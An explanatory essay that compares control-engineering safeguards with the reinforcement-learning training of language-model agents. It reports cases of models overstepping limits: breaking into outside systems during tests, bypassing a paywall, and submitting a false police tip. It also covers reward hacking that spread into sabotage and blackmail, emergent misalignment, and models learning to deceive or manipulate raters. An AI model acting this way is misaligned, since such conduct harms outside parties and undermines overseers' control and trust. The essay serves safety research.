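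Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual training method for language models, uses the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each token in the recorded text instead of directly limiting the distance. It typically stops pushing once the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. PPO allows this change because the ratio is 0.81, although the probability has moved by 19 percentage points. It restricts a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 because the ratio is 100, although the probability has moved by less than one percentage point. The paper's alternative limits an estimate of the distance itself. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets stricter limits for early tokens, because a change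 there affects all the text that follows.

Even a perfectly enforced trust region would be a weak replacement for a stability margin. The margin shrinks as the loop approaches instability, but the trust-region penalty depends on the range of rewards and the length of the task, not on how close the current policy is to causing harm. A trust region also protects only the reward that the developers measure, so guaranteeing higher thumbs ratings for GPT-4o would not have protected against flattery.

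*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) explains that the same kind of bound holds for any quantity developers can measure along the way, so they could apply it to the number of deleted files or unauthorized purchases as well as to the reward. This is closer to what a plant engineer wants, but someone has to define the harm first.

### Does distance predict forgetting?

Distance might still work as a warning sign even if these worst-case bounds are too loose for daily use. The best evidence for this concerns *forgetting*, the loss of earlier skills when a model learns something new. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated skills. They compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. Reinforcement learning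 caused much less forgetting at the same performance on the new task.

The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model would forget. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. The length of a step in parameter space is therefore a poor measure of how much it disturbs a neural network. Plant engineers compare the responses of two controllers for a similar reason.

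Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. In the image experiment, they calculated which correct answers would move the model least in KL divergence and used those answers for supervised fine-tuning. The model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, which suggests that how far the model moves matters more than the training method. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the model close to where it started because it learns from the model's own outputs. Cursor also trains its models this way.

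Later results are mixed. *GFT* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small mathematics model, with supervised fine-tuning moving the model furthest and causing the most forgetting. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, or about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six models in each comparison. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes much of the forgetting in supervised fine-tuning to a mismatch between the model and the source of the answers, and reports that one supervised fine-tuned model did better than the reinforcement-learning models on a difficult science test. KL divergence looks useful as a warning sign, but its link to forgetting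 seems too inconsistent for developers to base a safety limit on.

Learning from a model's own outputs can also miss old behaviors that have become rare, because, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out, a batch of training data may not contain any examples of them. If a behavior appears in one output in a thousand, a batch of 1,000 outputs misses it 37% of the time. In a coding assistant, the right response to a medical emergency could be such a behavior.

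### Narrow training with broad effects

Narrow training can make a model forget abilities it had before, and Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can also produce new harmful behavior in unrelated areas. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, some of its answers on other subjects expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world. They called this *emergent misalignment*. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions they picked afterwards as interesting, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance.

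Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models and scored more than a million responses. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. They compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, so the comparison excluded the general damage that any fine-tuning can do.

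Limiting the size of the updates reduced misalignment in these experiments. The models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping at the last version without significant misalignment kept 93% of the new skill on average. In one run, the largest model reached that level after 8 of 40 training steps. For GPT-4o, reducing the step size to 3% of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

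There are reasons not to rely too much on stopping early. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, one of the models they had stopped early behaved much like the fully trained version, so ordinary tests had made it look safer than it was. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong runs that improved broad alignment while fitting the training data equally well. The two results are compatible if stopping early works because the model learns less from the harmful data, rather than because it finds a safer way to learn the same thing.

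The risk also extends beyond large models and insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts outside those areas.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, which directly limits how far fine-tuning moves the model. With the penalty, 2.2% of answers to general questions were misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful legal advice, compared with 25.3% without it. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the rates were 0.4% with the penalty and 4.0% without it. The penalty didn't remove the whole effect, since the rate before fine-tuning was below 0.1%.

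The penalty also blocked some harmless learning, because a limit on distance restricts useful changes as much as dangerous ones of the same size. The researchers gave the model algebra problems in which the usual symbols had new meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning solved 30% to 38% of them, and fine-tuning with the penalty solved at most 1%. The penalty did no harm when the model had to learn to answer questions in Faroese.

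The best method overall in this study mixed in about 5% of carefully chosen examples of good behavior and did not limit the distance. It reduced misaligned answers to 0.8% for legal advice and 0.3% for code without preventing the model from learning the algebra. These results come from single training runs, but they suggest that expanding the criterion to include the behavior developers want to keep can work better than making every change smaller.

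Kaczér and colleagues also describe a finding by Soligo and colleagues that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change in the weights than becoming misaligned in one narrow area. If so, keeping the weights close to their old values could even favor general misalignment over the narrow kind.

### What a small update ensures

A small update makes the prediction of the reward more accurate and usually preserves more of the old skills. If developers can also limit the total variation over a whole task, the probability of any event, including a harm that nobody has thought to measure, can rise by no more than that limit.

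The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose an agent causes serious damage in 0.1% of its 200-step tasks, and an update changes its policy by at most 0.01% in total variation at each step. The total variation over a task is then at most 2%, so the rate of damage could rise to 2.1%, which is 21 times the old rate. To be sure that the rate no more than doubles, the developers would have to keep the distance below 0.0005% per step in every situation the agent might meet, including those missing from their data.

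Frequent updates add to the problem because small changes can accumulate. A company that releases a new version every five hours can make 33 updates in a week. If each moves the policy by 0.01% per step in the same direction, the total is 0.33% per step, and the behavior over a 200-step task could differ from the previous week's by up to 48%. Comparing each version only with the one before it would not reveal the accumulated change, so developers also need to compare new versions with a fixed baseline, using tests that the reward doesn't include.

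## When the possible actions are not fixed in advance

An agent can do something new even if nobody has updated it. The controller on Solvay's column could only turn the heating up or down. An agent with a web browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) and some passwords can reach any system that accepts its connection, including systems its developers have never heard of. Measuring the distance between an old policy and a new one doesn't help much with an action that neither policy has taken in any recording.

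### What the tuning model loses

Engineers know the range of a plant's inputs. An engineer who has tried a valve with 1,000 positions at 40% and 50% has a fair idea of what 45% will do. Now suppose developers allow an agent only one kind of action, posting a 100-token message on one website. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible messages, and two that differ by one word can have opposite effects. So even a very short list of permitted actions doesn't give the agent a known input range like a valve's.

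Trials on a plant also start from similar conditions. IFT relies on this when it combines recordings from two or three runs, and people put the model race cars back at a starting position after every episode. But a website may be different the next day, sometimes because of what the agent did there, and someone who got a strange message yesterday will read today's message differently.

Returning to the baseline is also a weaker safeguard for an agent than for a plant. On a plant, the old controller moves the same valve as the new one, so it can usually bring the process back. Developers can restore an agent's old weights within a day or so, but the old version can't undo the effects of an email people have read or recover a stranger's deleted records. The damage may be in a system that neither version is authorized to access.

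### Keeping a way back

Researchers had defined this problem mathematically well before language-model agents existed. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that most exploration algorithms assume *ergodicity*, meaning that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other. Under this assumption, the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. The assumption fails for a robot helicopter, which can't take off again after a crash.

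They therefore define safe exploration as keeping the ability to return. The agent explores from a home state s₀ with a policy π_o. At a random time T somebody recalls it, and it switches to a return policy π_r. The exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\Pr\big(\text{the agent gets from } S_T \text{ back to } s_0 \text{ under } \pi_r\big)\Big]\ge\delta$$

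S_T is the agent's state when it is recalled, and β is the agent's belief, which assigns a probability to each way the world might work. For the helicopter, δ is the probability that it can still land safely whenever the operator decides to stop.

Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample to each of three simpler definitions that seem just as good. One is to ban unsafe states and actions, which fails because the same action can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one. For example, if an agent manages a file and its only backup, deleting the file is reversible while the backup exists, and deleting the backup is harmless while the file exists, but doing both destroys the data. A list of permitted single actions can't allow the agent to delete either one while forbidding it from deleting both.

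Requiring only that some way back exists in every plausible world does not ensure that the agent can return safely, because it may not know which way to take. For example, it may know that one of two exits leads home and the other is fatal, without knowing which is which. A way back exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of picking it.

The remaining idea is to plan with the average of all plausible worlds. Suppose a backup system either always works or never does, with equal probability. In the average world, each attempt to restore a file independently has a 50% chance of success, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9%. The actual chance is 50%, however many times the agent tries.

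The correct definition is hard to use. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their way around this is a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It uses the average world after all, but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from every action:

$$\sigma_{s,a}=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[\min\big(0,\;P_{s,a,s'}-\mathbb{E}_\beta[P_{s,a,s'}]\big)\Big]$$

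Here P is the unknown probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Suppose an action leads home with probability 1 in one plausible world and 0.8 in another, and otherwise leaves the agent stuck. If the two worlds are equally likely, the true chance of getting home is 0.9. The penalty is −0.1, so the algorithm counts the chance as 0.8. If the required level is 0.85, the algorithm rejects this action even though it is safe enough. As long as the belief is right, it never accepts an action that falls below the required level.

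The method explored better in simulations, including one of Martian terrain, than classical methods, whose guarantees fail once the agent can get stuck. It handled grids of up to 50 by 100 squares. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives similar guarantees that the agent can return, with less computation, in worlds with finitely many states and no randomness in the effects of actions. Its test case was a rover on an unknown map.

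The algorithm would be much harder to apply to the internet than to a map, because it needs a list of states and a belief about what each action does in each state. For a browser agent, the state would have to include who has read which message and what they did about it. If the developers define "home" as the agent's own computer in its original condition, the agent can always return, but being able to return no longer protects anyone else.

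### Why an agent that tries everything meets every trap

In exchange for safety, Moldovan and Abbeel's agent may never learn what lies beyond a one-way door. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that no agent can be guaranteed to avoid the bad doors and still end up doing as well as possible if the guarantee has to cover a broad enough range of worlds.

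Let V be the discounted future reward an agent can expect, scaled so that the maximum is 1. V* is its value under the best possible policy, and V^π its value under the agent's own policy, both from the agent's present situation h_t. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal*: V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) goes to zero over time, with probability 1.
- It achieves this in every computable environment, including those with randomness whose probabilities a program could calculate.
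- The actual environment has no "heaven". The best achievable value stays clear of 1, so the agent never gets to a point where near-maximal reward is secured forever.

Under these assumptions, with probability 1, every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to bring about its destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second state incapacitated. They have a matching result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, whose shortfall only has to approach zero on average over time.

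To keep its guarantee of asymptotic optimality, the agent has to go on trying every sequence of actions. Suppose it stopped trying one sequence for good. There is another computable world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but where the neglected sequence leads to maximal reward. The agent would behave the same way there and miss the reward, so it wouldn't be optimal in that world. The no-heaven assumption excludes the case where an agent is already certain of near-maximal reward and could stop exploring because it has nothing left to gain. Cohen and colleagues add that their results cover every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time, even without this assumption.

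Nobody has deployed an agent with this guarantee, so the theorem doesn't predict how coding assistants will behave. It does mean that a developer can't promise an agent that will eventually find the best behavior in any world and also avoid traps along the way. Neither IFT nor the safe exploration methods for learned controllers come with such a promise.

If a trap was inaccessible from the beginning, the theorem holds trivially and nothing bad follows. A chess program, for example, can't destroy itself by playing chess. This is the theoretical case for restricting what an agent can reach before it starts exploring.

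### Asking for help

A person learning a dangerous job is told what kills people rather than finding out by trial and error. Cohen and colleagues apply this idea to an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor, and lets the mentor act more often when the agent expects to learn more from that. The agent's more modest guarantee is that its performance approaches the mentor's.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how often such an agent has to ask its mentor for help. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. In each round the agent faces a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff of an action is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs over all rounds. Small risks compound, so an agent that is 99.9% safe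 in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe.

In general, any algorithm either keeps asking in a fixed share of all rounds or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can do better under two conditions.

The mentor's rule for choosing must be one that a standard learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. For some kinds of rule, the situations must also be partly random, because an adversary who chose each one could prevent the learner from ever learning the rule.

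Advice also has to carry over between similar situations. Write μ(s, a) for the payoff of action a in situation s, and π_m(s) for the mentor's choice there. Then for any two situations s and s′,

$$\mu\big(s,\pi_m(s)\big)-\mu\big(s,\pi_m(s')\big)\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

so an agent that copies the mentor's answer from a nearby situation loses little safety. The agent can then act alone when the mentor chose the same action in something similar before, and ask when nothing similar is on record.

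If both conditions hold, the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, and so does the gap between the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the mentor's own chance of avoiding catastrophe. The share of rounds with questions can also fall slowly. For example, if the number of questions grew as the number of rounds to the power 0.9, the agent would ask in 40% of the first 10,000 rounds and 25% of the first million.

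For agents on the internet, the similarity condition seems to be the weak point. A practice network and a real company's network can look almost identical on a screen, but an action that is an exercise on the practice network is a break-in on the company's. It is therefore dangerous for the agent to apply a mentor's answer about the first network to the second. Somebody has to give the agent a description of its situation in which the two networks are far apart.

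### Low stakes and high stakes

Developers need less caution when no single decision matters much. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls these settings *low-stakes* and distinguishes them from *high-stakes* ones, in which a few bad decisions could do lasting damage. When the stakes are low, developers can let the agent make mistakes, collect the data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. They can aim for good average performance on the decisions that come up, without having to anticipate rare and tricky ones. The agent may do badly for a while in a new kind of situation, but the next round of training covers it.

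One way to measure the stakes of a decision is to compare a future in which the agent makes that decision badly but acts well ever after with one in which it acts well throughout. The difference is the harm that later good behavior can't repair. If no decision can cause a loss greater than c by this measure, and the agent makes at most n mistakes before retraining takes effect, the total loss is at most nc. For example, if an agent handles 10,000 tasks an hour, a new fault spoils 1% of them, and retraining takes five hours, the fault spoils 500 tasks. At a dollar each, that is a minor loss of $500, but the bound is useless if a single spoiled task could wipe a hospital's records.

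Cursor's Tab model is a clear low-stakes case, since the programmer can dismiss a bad suggestion with a keystroke. Tuning the column was also low-stakes, but only because the engineers had limits, alarms and a baseline that could recover the plant. The stakes therefore depend as much on the equipment around the learner as on the learner itself. They can also rise suddenly, as when an agent that sorts files comes across a password for the company's payment system.

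Slow harm is easy to misclassify. An agent that gives slightly bad advice to millions of people may never make a decision that looks important, but the effects may be permanent by the time anyone retrains it.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published several accounts of models acting on outside systems during tests. The most detailed, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four incidents in seven test runs. In each run, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because the test environment, which an outside partner had built, was misconfigured. No prompt specified which systems were part of the exercise. The models also ran without the cyberattack safeguards that released versions have.

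| Model | Its stated view of the setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and got into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that belonged to the exercise | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | A complete copy of the internet | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped on concluding that they were real |
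| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet analyzed in depth | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

In its first account, on July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents from a review of 141,006 runs. It described them as closer to operational failures because the models had regularly called the internet a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It now faulted the models themselves for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

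The evidence for the first fault comes partly from replays of the Mythos 5 run in which researchers changed how clear it was that the surroundings were real. Making this clearer led the model to mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. The internal model's decision to stop seems to have been partly luck, because it kept attacking in most replays.

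A false premise of this kind would also defeat Moldovan and Abbeel's safety condition. Suppose an agent wrongly believes there is a 99% chance that it is in a simulation, where a reset can undo anything. It would correctly calculate from this belief that every action has at least a 99% chance of being reversible, so every action would pass if the condition required 95%. Safety filters for learned controllers also depend on the accuracy of their models.

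The faulty configuration seems to be only part of the explanation, although Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented these four incidents. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise, again without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. The three incidents reported in July involved six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two rates count different things, and in most of those 141,006 runs the model may never have got online. But the rate of about one in five in the UK test suggests that the low July rate depended heavily on what the models could reach.

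All of these models had been told to break into something, unlike most users' agents. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

Milder cases came from more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data, got around the limits of their own web tool, or exploited a flaw in an outside server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports that in one case a model obtained vote totals that are public but normally sold for a fee, without touching any voter records. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these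 cases to be minimal.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted an invented tip to the Philadelphia police. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody acted on it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the developers' list of prohibitions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but it "did not rule out form submissions". Nobody had thought of a police tip line, and there is no reason to think that a longer list would have covered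 the next unforeseen action.

Anthropic has so far responded mostly by limiting what its agents can access and by interrupting them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a live classifier that can block an action, end the task and alert a person. In October the company also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. METR, an independent evaluation group, is investigating the four cybersecurity incidents.

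Anthropic also checked which safeguards would have worked. The new live monitors reliably caught the behavior. The classifiers that come with the released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents Anthropic studied in depth, and the classifiers in its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. In a simulated repeat of that incident, newer models took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true this time, so the 30% is hard to interpret.

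### Can permissions, sandboxes and undo restore a fixed action set?

An engineer might reply that these problems are avoidable, because developers choose which tools an agent gets. They can restrict the agent to approved actions, run it in a *sandbox* (an isolated computer environment), and give it an undo function. The action set would then be fixed again, and the tuning model would apply.

This reply is right for some tasks. A coding agent can edit a copy of a program on a machine without internet access, run the tests and hand over a list of changes. The developers can reset the machine after each trial, so they have repeatable starting conditions and a baseline that always recovers. But the agent loses access to current documentation and live services the program depends on, and a person has to review the changes before they take effect. Many companies already review code this way, so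 the review may add little work.

Restricting an agent's actions rules out more useful work when its task involves the outside world. A ban on form submissions would have stopped the police tip, but it would also have blocked much of what people do on websites, because search boxes and booking pages are forms too. A list of approved websites avoids some of this, but then the agent can't compare prices at a shop that isn't on the list.

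Asking a person to approve each action keeps the agent more useful but takes more of the person's time. If a task takes 200 steps and each approval takes 15 seconds, the person spends 50 minutes approving steps, which may be longer than doing the job by hand. If only 5% of steps need approval, the time drops to two and a half minutes, but somebody has to choose those steps beforehand, which is close to the original problem. A classifier can choose them, but it will sometimes be wrong.

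Developers can undo changes to things they control, such as files, databases and drafts. Outgoing messages and payments need a delay instead, so that someone can cancel them before they are sent. Delaying each message by ten minutes adds an hour to an arrangement that takes six messages. Nothing can undo a leak of private data once an outsider has read it.

A sandbox is software that works only if somebody configures it correctly, whereas a valve can't open beyond fully open, whatever the engineers believe. In the four incidents, the people running the tests believed the sandbox was closed when it wasn't. Developers can test the boundary before each trial, as an engineer would test an emergency shutdown. They also lose information by closing it, because a company that tests its web agents only on copies of websites learns less about how they behave on real ones, especially if the models can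 distinguish the two.

The help page for Anthropic's browser agent illustrates the compromises in daily use. Anthropic prohibits the agent from trading stocks, bypassing CAPTCHAs, entering sensitive data and collecting images of faces. It advises users to review proposed actions, especially on new websites, and to use a separate browser profile without access to bank, health or government accounts. A password manager can fill in a login without showing the agent the password. But once signed in, the agent can still do whatever the account allows, so choosing which account it uses matters more than hiding the password.

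This suggests that developers should limit the harm an agent can do when they can't list its possible actions. A prepaid card with $50 on it caps the loss from any purchase. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete records, whatever program it writes. Such limits turn some high-stakes tasks into low-stakes ones. They work best for money and data that belong to the user. They would not have helped the Philadelphia police, since the tip cost nothing to send and needed no account.

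## When the goal is not fixed in advance

A spending cap limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't change the agent's goal. Solvay's engineers chose the goal when they wrote the criterion, and tuning could change only the PID settings. Tuning can still remove something the engineers wanted if their criterion doesn't reward it.

### How tuning can cancel an integrator

Most industrial controllers contain an *integrator*, which adds up past errors. If a column stays slightly too cool, the accumulated error grows and the heating keeps rising until the temperature is back at the setpoint. Without an integrator, the temperature could stay slightly off the setpoint indefinitely. Engineers therefore often build one in permanently and tune only the rest of the controller.

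Hjalmarsson and colleagues explain why the rest of the controller can cancel the integrator. An integrator helps against slow disturbances, but it also delays the controller's response, which reduces the stability margin. If slow disturbances contribute little to the criterion, the delay outweighs the benefit, and the controller with the best score has no working integrator.

The noise on the artificial plant from earlier sections has no slow part, so the best controller is simply a gain of about 1.36. Suppose the engineers build in an integrator anyway:

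$$u(t)=u(t-1)-1.36\,\big[y(t)-b\,y(t-1)\big]$$

Here b is the setting to tune. If the output stays at 1, the input changes by −1.36(1 − b) at every step. With b = 0.9, the input falls by 0.136 per step, which pushes the output back down. With b = 1, the input doesn't change, so the integrator does nothing, and this value minimizes the criterion.

Because real data are noisy, tuning will give a value of b slightly above or below 1. At b = 0.99 the plant is stable, and a lasting deviation shrinks by about 0.9% per step. At b = 1.01 the input moves the wrong way and the deviation grows by about 0.9% per step, doubling roughly every 80 steps. At b = 1.001 doubling takes about 800 steps, so a short experiment could easily miss the instability.

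The remedy is to make slow errors count in the criterion, either by giving them more weight or by using a reference signal that varies slowly. This isn't enough for some plants, such as a tank whose level keeps rising whenever more liquid flows in than out. Such a plant can reach its setpoint without an integrator in the controller, so including one still doesn't improve the criterion. For these plants, Hjalmarsson and colleagues recommend adding an artificial constant push to the plant's input. On the artificial plant, a push of 1 would leave the output 0.64 off target with b = 1. That adds about 0.2 to a criterion of 0.62, so cancelling the integrator no longer improves the criterion.

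Engineers can also add an integrator of fixed strength alongside the tunable part, so that no setting can cancel it. Both remedies depend on someone knowing what the criterion left out, which is harder with a learning agent.

### Rewards for cheating

Cursor's Composer learned to make broken tool calls because its reward accidentally favored them, but that fault stayed within one kind of task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can lead to much broader misbehavior. They trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

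Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an open 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that a correct program would fail. The prompt described ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran or writing the expected answers into the code.

The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one attempt in ten cheats, it scores 1 against an average of 0.1, so training strongly favors it. Once all ten cheat, none beats the average and learning stops. In the runs where cheating appeared, almost 100% of attempts cheated by the end of training, which took only 24 steps.

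Jose and Stastny then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system that monitors AI. In another, it was a trading assistant that could frame a colleague for a legal violation to expand its own role. An automated auditor also tried 101 scenarios designed to provoke bad behavior. Models that had learned to cheat were clearly more misaligned than those that hadn't. Training on the same problems without loopholes didn't have this effect.

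*Inoculation prompting* was the mitigation that worked best for MacDiarmid and colleagues. During training, developers tell the model in the prompt that cheating is acceptable in this case. In Jose and Stastny's runs, the models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to.

A likely explanation is that a model has learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad behavior. If the prompt permits cheating, the model can cheat without acting like a generally dishonest programmer. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a similar idea on models that learn by imitating examples. They trained a small model entirely on solutions that cheated, with prompts that asked for such solutions. After training with two of the four prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more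 often than before when given a normal prompt.

The method is sensitive to wording, though. When Wichers and colleagues changed an instruction in a sycophancy test from "behave as if" the user's solution is correct to "respond as if" it is, most of the benefit disappeared. Results also differ between studies. According to Jose and Stastny, another replication of Anthropic's experiment found no measurable benefit. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that models trained with the method still cheated on 23% to 45% of coding tasks, depending on the prompt, compared with about 50% under the training prompt without mitigation. Anthropic has nevertheless used the method to train some Claude models, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

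Inoculation limits how far the damage spreads but leaves the faulty reward in place. Developers who can find the loophole should close it, just as an engineer would correct the criterion.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that has no loophole. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the right-hand end.

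In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent remains capable in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. To distinguish this from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare whether the agent's behavior is better explained as that of an agent optimizing some reward or as that of a device following a rule without any aim. If the first explanation fits better and the agent still earns little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralized.

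The two goals were indistinguishable in training because running right earned as much as going for the coin. Suppose a share q of the training levels have a randomly placed coin worth 10 points, and running right misses it 80% of the time. Going for the coin then earns 8q more points per level on average. With q = 0, the difference is zero, however long the training lasts. With q = 2%, it is 0.16 points, which is small but always favors the coin.

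In the experiment, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. This works for the same reason as the artificial push on the plant, which makes the criterion depend on something that hadn't affected it before. But a little variety wasn't enough in a similar experiment, where a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

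Developers can also give rare situations more weight in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested training methods that concentrate on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In simple grid worlds, these methods were more robust to goal misgeneralization than training on randomly varied levels.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested what happens when agents train on one goal and then another. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular color and shape. Twelve agents, one for each possible goal object, had a single training stage. The other 96 were copies of these, trained in a second stage to reach one of eight of the same 12 objects. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs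 of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

The agents had fairly consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in their training determined how they should choose. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

The agent also kept valuing features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't have them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

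These agents are tiny compared with language models, but the result matters to anyone who updates an agent in steps. Developers have no formula for predicting how a neural network will respond to new inputs, whereas an engineer can use a PID controller's formula to calculate its response to a new temperature. Good performance on the latest reward also doesn't show that the agent has lost its earlier goals.

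### Influence on the people who give feedback

When users' ratings are the reward, an agent can also raise its score by influencing the users. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to reverse showed a mild form of this. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied more extreme forms with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from a safety-trained model with 8 billion weights, then repeatedly collected conversations with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and trained the model on them.

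| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about personal problems | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a ticket when the system fails | Not mentioning the error | Say the booking worked, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

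These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, and the researchers found similar effects in other models with up to 27 billion weights. In the conversations about personal problems, they also tested a case where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from clues about their character and harmfully encouraged them, while it behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

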